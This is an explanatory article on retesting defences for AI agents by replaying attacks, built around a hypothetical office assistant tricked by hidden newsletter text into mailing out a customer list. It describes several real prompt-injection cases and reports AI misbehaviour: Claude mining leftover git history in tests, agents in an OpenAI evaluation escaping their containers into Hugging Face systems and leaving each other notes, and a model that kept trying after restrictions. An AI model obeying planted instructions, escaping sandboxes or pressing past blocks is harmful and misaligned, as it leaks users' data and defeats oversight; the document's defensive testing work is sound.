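# Retesting Mitigations for AI Agents by Replaying the Attack

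## How AI agents are attacked and which controls are meant to stop it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can send messages, change files or run commands. Attackers can exploit that connection by planting instructions where the agent will read them. When such an attack succeeds, the operators add a control (also called a mitigation), such as narrower permissions or a requirement that a person approve certain actions. Retesting means running the same attack on the changed system to find out whether the control stops it. This is routine in ordinary software security, but it is harder to do well with agents because of how they work.

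A language model on its own only writes text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called the harness, that gives the model instructions and memory and carries out its requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the harness of its Managed Agents system as a loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to the right infrastructure. A tool call is model output in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to give it, such as `send_mail` with a recipient, a subject and a body. The harness executes the call and returns the result as more text, and the model continues from there. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways attackers can get into such systems, describes the cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating the stored state, until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

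These actions pass through the harness, so software or a person can still stop them outside the model. Dehghantanha recommends that developers treat the model's output as untrusted code and validate it before anything runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing one model in one harness. A good result may therefore not hold if either changes.

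### How text becomes an action

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page as one run of text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing instructions into something the agent will later read, without interacting with the agent directly. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a CV with hidden text instructing a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate.

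David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can fix SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a small chunk of text, from all the previous tokens, regardless of who wrote them. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so he advises designers to reduce its likelihood and the damage it can do.

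*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models then at the frontier, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants had the unusual advantages of reading the conversation beforehand and knowing exactly which action they had to provoke. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they are weak evidence of how often real attackers succeed. However, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so even a low success rate is a serious risk when strangers can send the agent as much mail as they like.

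Researchers have also found working products vulnerable to the technique. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a calendar invitation with instructions in its description field. When the user later asked Google's Gemini assistant a harmless question about the week's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could open in many company set-ups. Google has since fixed the flaw. Criminals have used the technique too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security firm Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign whose emails carried an ordinary lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. Barracuda did not give the campaign's size.

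An agent can also overstep its task with no attacker involved. The clearest examples in Anthropic's guide are mild. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the git history (the record of changes to a code project) left over from earlier trials. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy for a flight booking. It failed the test as written, although its solution would have been better for the customer. An agent that can find such a loophole might also get around a spending limit.

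The difference between an outside attack and an unprompted overstep matters much less for retesting than for investigating an incident. In both cases, the tester recreates the situation in which the agent took the unwanted action, switches the control on, and checks whether the action still goes through. After an attack, that situation includes the attacker's text, whereas an overstep has to be reconstructed from the user's request and whatever the agent found in its environment, which can take more work. Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that harm sometimes comes from a combination of individually authorised actions. In such cases, there may be no single message for the tester to save and resend.

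### The office assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant with three tools: `read_mail`, `read_file` and `send_mail`. An employee asks it each morning to summarise the inbox. One morning the inbox contains what looks like a supplier's newsletter, with an instruction in white type on a white background to send the company's customer list to an outside address. The run then goes as follows.

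1. The employee asks for the summary, and the model writes a call to `read_mail`.
2. The harness fetches the messages and passes their text to the model, hidden lines included.
3. The model writes a call to `read_file` for the customer list, which the employee never mentioned.
4. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the text in front of the model.
5. The model writes a call to `send_mail`, with the outside address as recipient and the list in the body.
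6. The harness sends the message.
7. The model writes the summary of the inbox, and the employee reads it.

The list leaves the company only when the harness sends the message. After that, nobody can recall it, and the employee may not know anything happened, because the assistant's summary can look normal. Dziemian and colleagues built a similar scenario, in which a fake marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In nearly all their scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign of it. Anyone retesting the office assistant should therefore check the sent mail folder, because the assistant's summary is poor evidence of what it did.

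Together, these three ordinary tools give one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, advise against this combination. Removing any one of the three eliminates most of the risk.

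### Where the controls sit

Least privilege means giving the agent only the tools, data and rights that its task needs. The administrator sets these limits before the run begins. An assistant that only summarises mail does not need `send_mail`, and without it the theft stops at the fifth step because the harness has no `send_mail` tool to run. If staff want the assistant to send messages, the administrator can restrict it to addresses inside the company, or keep the customer list out of the folders that `read_file` can open.

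How far to cut an agent's privileges is harder to decide. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose that an agent should never be able to fetch a record that its user could not fetch through the normal application. That is sensible, but it would not protect the office assistant if the employee is allowed to see the customer list. David C reports a stricter rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing text from an outside party has its privileges reduced to those of that party. An assistant that has just read a stranger's newsletter could then do no more than the stranger could. It would also be less useful, because people want it in large part to read mail from strangers.

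An approval gate holds an action until a person approves it. In the example, the harness would show the employee the recipient and contents of the `send_mail` call and send the message only if the employee agrees. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and for changes to vendors' details. Rittenhouse and Johnson would route every high-impact action to a person, regardless of the confidence score the system gives it. How well the gate works depends on what the person can see and whether they check it.

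A runtime control is software that checks each proposed action before the harness carries it out. Here it might compare the recipient with a list of permitted addresses and refuse the call if there is no match. Rittenhouse and Johnson favour a version that refuses anything no rule expressly allows, and they consider this the most important design pattern for securing agents. Such a check can block an action even when the hidden text has taken full control of the model's behaviour. It can overlap with least privilege, because a ban on outside recipients could be enforced by the mail server's permissions or by the checking software. However, an administrator sets permissions in advance, while a runtime control checks actions during the run and can take account of what the agent has just read.

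Two other common defences act on the model itself. One is a prompt instruction to ignore commands found in mail or files, which works only if the model follows it. The other is training the model to obey planted text less often, which makes harmful tool calls less likely but does not block any that the model still makes.

### Why a control needs a test

Installing a control does not show that the attack has stopped working. The administrator may have put the approval gate on the wrong tool, or written a rule that checks the main recipient of a message but not the people copied on it. The control may also run as designed and still be too weak to stop the attack.

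*CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, found weaknesses in two prompt-based defences that only a test would reveal. It ran 15 trials per condition. With a general warning that tool outputs and error messages might contain unsafe instructions, attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% on GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy restricting specific kinds of dangerous behaviour reduced those rates to 6.0% and 11.3%. But under the policy the agents completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 100% and 88.7% under the warning. A retest should therefore include ordinary tasks as well as attacks, because otherwise an agent that has become nearly useless will pass.

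A control can just as easily be credited with stopping attacks that would have failed without it. *Conartist* (2026) examines attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen. With one attack method, StepJack, the planted text reached the agent in 401 cases, but the harmful operation did not follow in 298 of them (74.3%). If an operator had installed an approval gate the day before, the gate would have appeared to stop most of the attacks, even if it had never received a request for approval.

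Ordinary security practice already has a rule for retesting fixes. A penetration test is an authorised simulated attack that shows how far an intruder could get. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) sets requirements for organisations that handle payment card data. In the current version, 4.0.1, Requirement 11.4.4 tells them to correct the exploitable weaknesses that a penetration test finds, and adds that "Penetration testing is repeated to verify the corrections." The Council was still publishing guidance on this version in July 2026 (Malone, 2026, *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*). Neighbouring requirements call for new tests at least once a year and after any significant upgrade or change. According to the standard's guidance notes, a test that finds nothing usually reflects shortcomings in the tester's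 work and should not count in the system's favour.

The rule also applies to agents, but repeating the attack is harder, first because agents behave randomly. Given the same email, the same model can follow the hidden text and send the customer list in one run, then ignore the text in the next. An attack that works one time in four will fail three times in a row about 42% of the time with no control in place, so a single failed rerun is weak evidence that a control works. The tester needs enough runs to distinguish the control's effect from chance.

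Agents also carry state from one run to the next in files, logs and long-term memory. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes flaws that the security firm Radware found in ChatGPT's connections to email and other services. Hidden text in a message could make ChatGPT leak data, and one variant of the attack was meant to store a malicious command in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI fixed the problem in December 2025 but did not detail how. Chu warns that a document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

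Such leftovers can skew a retest in either direction. The office assistant might send the list because of a note in its memory from the original attack, even though the new control would have stopped the email by itself. Or it might refuse because it once recorded that newsletter as suspicious, and testers would wrongly credit the control. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment, which for an agent has to include its memory as well as its files.

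## How to rerun an attack on a fresh system

A retest is a controlled comparison. The tester runs the same attack on identical copies of the system, with the new control off in some runs and on in others, and counts how often the harm occurs in each group. If the copies differ in any other way, that difference may explain the result. For the office assistant that mailed out the customer list, the procedure goes as follows.

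1. Save the newsletter exactly as it arrived, along with the employee's request and every tool call and result from the run that went wrong.
2. Note the versions of the model, the harness, the tools, the policy rules and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Save the assistant's memory as it stood before the newsletter arrived.
3. Build a test copy from these records, with an invented customer list. Route the outside address to a mailbox that the tester owns.
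4. Run the attack several times with the control off. These baseline runs show whether the attack still works in the test copy.
5. Switch on one control and run the attack again, rebuilding the copy before every run.
6. After each run, open the receiving mailbox and see whether the list arrived.
7. Leave the control on and give the assistant ordinary work, such as summarising a harmless inbox or answering a customer, to find out what the control breaks.

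Testing one control at a time shows which ones work, which matters because companies often add several after an incident. Suppose this company blocks the assistant from opening the customer list and also adds an approval gate to `send_mail`. If the list doesn't leak when both controls are on, nobody can tell whether the gate helped. An administrator who later restores access to the file would be relying on a gate that may never have worked. A final set of runs with every control on is still worthwhile because that is the system the company will use.

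If the attack fails in every baseline run, the provider may have updated the model since the incident, or the test copy may lack something the attack needed. Further runs with the control on would not show whether the control works, so the tester should go back to the records and find out what is different.

### Recording the attack and rebuilding the system

A saved chat is rarely enough to rebuild a run. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging multi-agent systems, requires the task, starting state, code and configuration to stay fixed for a faithful reconstruction. The record must also contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected later steps. For the office assistant, that includes the order in which `read_mail` returned the messages, since the model might treat the newsletter differently if it came last.

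The record should also include the computer's resource limits. Anthropic varied the working memory available to a coding agent up to fivefold, over 227 problems with ten attempts at each, and scores rose with memory by about 1.5 percentage points. The tester can remove this small effect by giving every run the same resources.

Even with a complete record, the model may act differently when the attack is rerun. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because providers process requests in batches of changing size, which slightly alters the arithmetic. The paper therefore reports how often the rerun's actions match the original ones and doesn't claim that the run is reproducible. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed did replay exactly, but most companies rent their models and have to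 repeat the run instead.

For a retest, the baseline run needs to end in the same harm as the original attack by roughly the same route, but the wording along the way can differ. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways of reconstructing failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps. A strict comparison of the printed text showed a large difference between the two methods, but most of it disappeared when the comparison used the final database and the task checker's verdict.

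The tester must also decide where the rerun begins. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, describe a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of indirect prompt injection. It can repeat the recorded steps until the agent reads the planted text and then let the agent act freely, or it can run the whole task from the start. Wang and colleagues used full runs for their main results because some defences plan or gather evidence during the task and need to do so in the run that tests them. But in a full run, the agent may take another route and never open the planted text.

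Their toolkit can plant the attack text by changing a record in the test environment, which the agent then reads as it would a real message, or by altering a tool's output before the agent receives it. All the published experiments altered the tool's output. Someone retesting the office assistant should put the newsletter in the test mailbox, because a filter that strips hidden text from incoming mail would never process text inserted into a tool's output.

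### What has to be reset

State left over from an earlier run can cause a false pass or a false failure, and either result can be wrongly attributed to the control. The table gives an example of each for the office assistant.

| State | Leftover that causes a false pass | Leftover that causes a false failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The employee complained about the newsletter in an earlier message, so the model ignores it. | The list's contents are still in the conversation, so the model can mail them although a new rule blocks the file. |
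| Long-term memory | A note marks the supplier as suspicious. | A note from the original attack tells the assistant to send the list every morning. |
| Files | Someone moved the customer list after the incident, so `read_file` finds nothing. | An investigator left a copy of the list in a folder that the assistant can still open. |
| Caches | The harness serves yesterday's inbox, which does not contain the newsletter. | The harness serves a stored copy of the list after the administrator has blocked the original. |
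| Credentials | The mail password has expired, so `send_mail` fails whatever the message. | A login token from before the change still carries the old permissions. |
| Earlier approvals | The gate has stored the employee's refusal of this recipient and rejects the message without asking. | The gate reuses an approval that the employee gave in an earlier run. |

Stale cached data can cause harm without any text from an attacker. In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents genuine tool results that belonged to a different task, delivered through caches, queues and recovery software. In one example, an agent asked to cancel one order received the status of another and cancelled that one. Across eight models, three agent frameworks and seven scenarios, agents left the system in a wrong final state in 64.9% of trials on average, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.9%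 to 96.7%. A tester who sees the assistant act on the wrong file should therefore check where its data came from before concluding that the control failed.

An agent can copy credentials into its memory. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 20 test tasks in which a user makes a legitimate request for the agent to read a project's configuration file and save the key findings to memory. The agent saves the passwords too. Replacing the agent's stored logins would not remove those copies, and a later run could use them if they still worked.

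Testers can easily forget to reset shared services because these sit outside the copy they rebuild. A new container that connects to those services can still pick up what earlier runs left there. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, every run had its own isolated container, but agents in separate runs left notes for one another in a software-package service that the containers shared, and agents in later runs found them.

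Testers can check directly whether a reset worked. LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, tests the separation between an agent's sessions by planting a marker in one session and looking for it in the next. If the agent can produce the marker, or any tool returns it, information has carried over. Before retesting the office assistant, the tester can run the same check by putting a nonsense word in its memory, its files and a chat message, rebuilding the system, and searching for the word.

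Fresh state is a known clean starting point. For a retest, the best one is usually the system as it was just before the attack, rather than an empty one. An assistant with a blank memory might not know where the customer list is, and the attack would then fail for a reason that disappears once the assistant learns the location.

### Sorting the results

With the control on, each run can end in one of three ways: the assistant attempts the harmful action and the control stops it, the assistant never attempts it, or the list leaks. A run is called an exercised run if the assistant attempts the action, since only then can the control act.

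Suppose the list got out in 12 of 20 baseline runs. The tester then does another 20 runs with the approval gate on. In nine of them, the assistant writes the harmful `send_mail` call and the person playing the employee rejects it. In the other 11, the call never appears. The attack success rate has fallen from 60% to zero, but only nine runs tested the gate. The model behaved differently in the other 11, possibly by chance. The next section covers the statistical question of how many runs need to test the gate.

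Runs in which the attack text never reached the agent should form a separate group, because they test neither the model nor the control. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 27 of 183 attacks could not be scored even with no defence in place, for reasons that included undelivered text and technical errors. Their headline success rates count undelivered attacks as failures, which can make a defence look more effective than it is. CaMeL, a defence built into the software around the model, let through no attacks in AppWorld, but Wang and colleagues caution that difficulties in delivering the planted text affected its results.

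An attack can also be underway when a run looks uneventful. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies planted text that causes no visible action when the agent first reads it but is meant to put the attacker's content into the agent's memory, where it can influence later sessions. So even if the assistant has not attempted to send the list, the tester should compare its memory before and after the run. If there is a new entry that the employee's request does not explain, the run should be classed as "not attempted" only provisionally, until another session on the same copy shows whether the entry has any effect.

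The tester checks the outside system to judge whether the attack succeeded, as with the sent mail folder. Anthropic judges a booking assistant by whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the assistant says. Zhi and colleagues apply the same idea by recording whether the misleading result reached the agent, whether the agent then chose a wrong action, whether the surrounding software accepted that action, and whether a separate checker later found the damage in the stored data. From these records, a tester can see how far each attack got.

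Published success rates do not always measure an attack's outside effect. For most of their attacks, Wang and colleagues count a success when the agent requests the harmful tool call, even if the call never runs. They separately record whether a defence blocked the call. By their success measure, the nine runs in which the approval gate held the message would all count as successful attacks. This measure is reasonable for testing whether a model was deceived, but someone using it to choose a gate could reject one that works.

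If the attack succeeds with the control on, the tester needs to check the control's log, because the mailbox looks the same whether or not the gate prompted the employee. If the employee was prompted and approved the action, the company has to improve what the gate shows or how people use it. If there was no prompt, somebody may have attached the gate to the wrong tool.

The ordinary tasks should closely resemble the attacks. *CARI* paired each attack with a harmless request that arrived by the same route and needed the same or a closely related skill. Its completion figures, which fell sharply under the strict policy, come from these pairs. For the office assistant, a good match for the attack would be an employee's own request to send a file to a known customer. An easier task, such as summarising three internal messages, would pass under almost any control. Defences can block much of an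 agent's ordinary work. In AppWorld, CaMeL cut the agent's score on ordinary tasks from 82.5% to 33.7%. On a set of command-line tasks, it let no attacks through, but the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell from 82.2% to zero.

It also helps to run the attacked task once with the control on and the attack text removed. Wang and colleagues do this for every task and exclude any attack whose success condition the clean run already meets. If the office assistant sometimes mails the customer list to an outside accountant without being attacked, the tester needs a more precise definition of success before counting successful attacks.

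### Testing a system that people already use

Testing on a fresh copy isolates the effect of the control, but employees will use an assistant that has accumulated months of notes, files and approvals. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) examines OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer. At every session, OpenClaw loads files that hold its memory, identity and skills, and both the agent and its owner keep changing those files. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) warns that such changes can gradually push an agent towards unsafe behaviour through routine conversation, with no attacker involved. A control that relies on the model's caution might therefore pass when it is installed but become less effective over the following months.

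The company therefore needs a second test on a copy of the assistant as it is now, including everything it has accumulated. The copy should not be able to reach real customers or send real mail. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful pattern. The researchers planted malicious instructions in the memory files of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and gave the agents a harmless task that would reveal any effect. They then ran an ordinary session on an unrelated task, in which the agent might rewrite or tidy its memory, followed by another revealing task. The agents kept their state throughout. Instructions already in the files could affect current and later sessions, but the researchers found it difficult to get an agent to overwrite those files through untrusted outside content. The attacks' success also varied a good deal between models and between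 the attackers' aims, so a company cannot safely assume the result holds for a different agent.

The two tests are most informative when they disagree. If the gate holds on the fresh copy but the list gets out on the used one, the tester should look for what the used copy has that the fresh one lacks, perhaps an old login token or a stored approval. In the fresh test, the tester would remove such a leftover as an error, but on the used copy it is a real weakness that an attacker could exploit. If the gate fails on the fresh copy, the company has to fix it whatever the result on the used copy.

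After an attack, the operators may also want to clean the assistant's memory without wiping it. *Selective Revocation and Replay*, a small study published on Uyar's own website, tested a way to do this. The system records which input led to which memory entry. Once someone identifies the malicious input, the system withdraws everything derived from it, then repeats the affected memory-writing steps using only clean material.

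Uyar first compared this method with simpler ones in scripted tests without a live model. A full reset ended the attack's influence but erased everything useful the agent had remembered. Rolling back to an earlier saved state and redoing the later work kept 75% of the useful facts and took 17 extra model calls. In agents that retrieve individual memories, Uyar's method kept the same share with 9 extra calls. In agents that keep one running summary, it had to fall back on the ordinary rollback and saved no calls.

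The live part was much smaller. Uyar used one local model, qwen2.5:14b, on two sequences of tasks that relied on retrieved memories, and ran each sequence three times with the repair and three times without. The attack still worked in all six runs without the repair and had no effect in the six with it. In the repaired runs, the agent also answered correctly and remembered the useful fact it had been given. In one sequence, the malicious file had left a note directing travel-expense questions to a restricted document. The repair removed the note and kept a legitimate fact about the expense limit.

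Six successes out of six is encouraging, but Uyar expected the clearest effect in these two settings, and the live runs on summary memory were less stable. The tests also assumed that someone had already found the malicious input, which may be the hardest part after a real attack. Uyar's comparison is still a good model for retesting a repaired memory, because the unrepaired runs show that the attack was still active and the later questions show what was lost in the repair.

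AWS Security Agent, a commercial product that runs penetration tests on applications, retests a fix on the same target rather than on a fresh rebuild. According to AWS's *Revalidate penetration test findings*, a customer who has fixed a weakness can ask the product to repeat the validation steps for that finding alone, but must first deploy the fix to the original target. The product marks the finding "Active" if it reproduces the weakness and "Resolved" if it cannot.

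Retesting the same target covers the deployment people actually use, with its real settings and accumulated data. It is also quick, since nobody has to build a copy. But it includes no run with the fix switched off, so the customer cannot tell whether the fix or some other change since the first test made the difference. "Resolved" means that one attempt to reproduce the problem failed, which does not prove that the problem was repaired. If the agent has a memory, the earlier test may itself have changed the target.

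### Live reruns and old logs

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a live retest of an internal model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had paused access to the model after it took unwanted actions that the usual evaluations had missed. Among other changes, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the agent's whole course of action and can pause the session and alert the user. The company then rebuilt a "small set" of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. It then restored limited access.

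This is close to the procedure for the office assistant, and few companies have published anything like it. However, OpenAI does not say how many environments it used or how many actions the safeguards caught and missed. It also warns that the model may not attempt the same misaligned action in every rerun, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Without knowing how often the model tried again, an outsider cannot work out what share of its attempts the safeguards stopped. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember instructions better in long sessions, but does not say whether the replay used the retrained version.

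The severity ratings also deserve some caution. One miss that OpenAI lists as low severity was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. A tester assessing a control should rate such an action by what it would have done, because the next one may not time out.

Instead of rerunning an attack live, testers can apply the new control to recordings of old runs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did this with auto-review, a mode of its Codex coding product in which another model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. The evaluations that led to the incident had not used auto-review. In preliminary experiments on rollouts (full records of agent runs) from the incident, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each rollout it tested.

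Scoring logs takes few resources and does not require anyone to recreate a dangerous situation. The harmful actions are also certain to be in the log, whereas in a live rerun the agent may never attempt them. Scoring logs is a sensible first check, since a reviewer that misses the recorded actions is unlikely to do better in a live run. But a log cannot show what the agent would have done after a block, because nothing blocked it in the recorded run.

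Suppose a reviewer checks the log of the office assistant's original run and flags the `send_mail` call. In the log, the harness sends the message and the assistant writes its summary. If the reviewer had been active during the run, the harness would have returned a refusal, and the model might then have given up, tried another address, or told the employee that a routine message needed approval. The log shows none of these responses, and the company needs to know about the last two. OpenAI's July account suggests that this matters in practice, because earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and the new one often kept trying.

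Scoring a reviewer against a recorded log can make the score too low or too high. If a log contains ten dangerous actions and the reviewer flags the first, the other nine might never have happened once the first was blocked, so counting them as misses would make the score too low. The score would be too high if the agent might instead have reacted to the refusal with an action that appears in no log and that the reviewer would not recognise.

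Logs also can't reliably show how people would have responded to an alert. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but a different monitoring tool had already raised an alert on June 27 about activity in the same series of evaluations. Staff investigated, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

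OpenAI's August report also includes fresh runs from a new evaluation, which measures how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during the same kind of cybersecurity exercise. With the harness and system prompt that Codex customers get, instead of the lighter prompts used for research models, that propensity could fall to less than 1% relative to baseline. These runs are better evidence about behaviour than the scored logs because the model could react to its restrictions. But OpenAI calls them preliminary too and gives neither the number of runs nor the absolute rates. The harness and prompt also changed together, so the result does not show how much each contributed, which matters to a company that can copy the prompt but not the harness.

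A tester can also combine the two methods. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run, then replays the run with some steps taken from the recording and others run live with new code. To test a fix in a tool, it replays the model's original harmful request from the recording and runs the repaired tool live. This ensures that the fix is tested against the dangerous action, which the agent might never attempt in a fully live run.

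Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents they built, including an email sent to too wide an audience and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the test failed the unguarded tool and passed the repaired one. When they served every step from the recording, the test could not distinguish the two tools, because the new code never ran. They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the test caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. The method therefore works well for checking a rule in a tool after each code edit. But they used scripted stand-ins for the model, so their tests cannot show how a real agent responds to being refused, even when the later steps run live.

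## What a failed attack does and does not prove

Suppose the tester rebuilds the office assistant, switches on the approval gate and reruns the newsletter attack, and the customer list stays inside the company. The gate may have stopped the attack, or the attack may have failed by chance, because the model's behavior varies randomly between runs. More runs of the same attack can settle which explanation is right. Finding out what happens when an attacker rewrites the newsletter takes a different kind of test.

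### How much luck can explain

In the earlier example, the list leaked in 12 of 20 baseline runs and in none of the 20 runs with the gate on. If the gate had made no difference, the 12 leaks would have been equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40 runs. The chance of all 12 falling in the baseline group would then be about 1 in 44,000, so luck is a very poor explanation for the drop. Luck is harder to rule out when the attack succeeds less often at baseline. If the list had leaked in only two of the 20 baseline runs, the chance of both leaks falling in that group would be about one in four.

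The comparison shows that the success rate fell, but not that it fell to zero. If the attack still works with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester can ask how high p could be before a streak like this had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the attack fails in all 20 replays, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 13.9%. An attack that still worked one time in eight would fail all 20 replays about 7% of the time.

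That figure describes the model and the gate together. To judge the gate alone, the tester should count only the exercised runs, in which the assistant tried to send the list. There were nine of these in the earlier example, which puts the bound on the gate's own failure rate at 28.3%. With only six, the bound would be 39.3%. The employee could refuse all six requests even if they normally approve one in three. The gate's own rate matters because the provider may release a model update that follows hidden text more readily, and the gate would then have to stop attempts that the old model never made.

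The table applies the formula to other numbers of clean runs. The last column gives the chance that an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once if the true success rate equaled the bound.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% | 99.3% |
| 9 | 28.3% | 96.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 77.6% |
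| 60 | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 25.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the assistant attempts the theft in three runs out of ten, the tester needs about 200 runs to get 60 that exercise the control. It is often less work to pass the recorded `send_mail` call directly to the control, much as Chawla and Koul did with their repaired tools. The value of repeating the call then depends on the control. A rule that compares the recipient with a fixed list returns the same result every time, so one run per call is enough and further runs should use different calls. A human approver's decisions do vary, but someone who sees the same suspicious request 60 times in an afternoon will soon stop responding as they normally would.

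The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance. If the attack's true success rate is 10%, all 20 runs in a batch will fail about 12% of the time. A tester who changes nothing and repeats the batch each time an attack succeeds has a nearly even chance of getting a batch with no successful attacks within five batches.

### Many tries at a low rate

A control that lets through 2% of attacks is strong against a single email, but an attacker can send a hundred. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and one success is enough for a theft like that of the customer list.

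To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, a tester would need to replay the attack more than 2,800 times without it succeeding once. Few companies will run that many tests, which is a good reason to prefer controls that someone can also check by reading the rule.

The 87% figure holds only if the tries are independent, and often they are not. Suppose two messages in every hundred always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one message a hundred times then has a 2% chance of success, while one who sends a hundred different messages still has roughly an 87% chance. Earlier attempts can also affect later ones. A security team that notices the third email may block the sender, which lowers the risk. The risk rises if the attacker learns from each refusal, and it may also rise if the assistant stores part of one email in its memory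 before it reads the next.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) is a real example of small samples and clustered results. The study tested agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems by reading logs, where an outsider can often plant text by triggering an error message. Shah wrote 32 attacks and ran each five times on eight models, intercepting the commands so that none took effect. With only five runs, the upper bound on an attack's success rate is still 45% even if every run fails.

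Shah mostly reports results pooled by model, with 160 runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never executed a planted command word for word, and Shah gives the 95% interval as 0% to 2.3%. (The upper end is slightly higher than the formula above would give because a two-sided interval allows for error in both directions.) The calculation treats the 160 runs as independent, but the paper's results suggest that they cluster by attack. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five runs and obeyed a disguised one in all five. If every attack gave the same result in all five of its runs, Shah would in effect have 32 observations per model, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would rise to 10.9%. For questions about attacks in general, running 32 attacks five times each is therefore usually more informative than running one attack 160 times.

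Shah's zero also counts only runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued the attacker's exact command. In 31 of the same 160 runs, the model issued a different dangerous command that it had come up with itself after reading the planted text. It issued none in 50 runs on harmless logs. A tester who searched only for the attacker's exact command would have missed those 31 runs.

Shah's study also tests a simple mitigation, an added instruction to report findings and not execute any fixes. With it, GPT-4o's rate of obeying the attacks fell from 52.5% to 0 of 160 runs, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 86.2% to 30.0%. Against the same attacks, the instruction was a near-complete defence for GPT-4o but a poor one for Llama.

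CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), produced an early government result on repeated attempts. Its January 2025 report, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, covers agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated the attacks. That increase is large, but smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent, because two independent tries at 57% each would have an 82% chance of at least one success. The attacks probably succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and kept failing in others, so the overall average doesn't describe either group well.

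### When the attacker changes the attack

All these calculations assume that the next attack resembles the ones in the test. That assumption can quickly become false, as a case involving OpenAI's ChatGPT shows. In September 2025, the security firm Radware (2025) announced a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which it named ShadowLeak. The flaw affected users who had connected ChatGPT to Gmail and let it browse the web. When a user merely asked for a summary of the day's mail, hidden instructions in an email could make the agent open the attacker's URL with private data from the mailbox attached.

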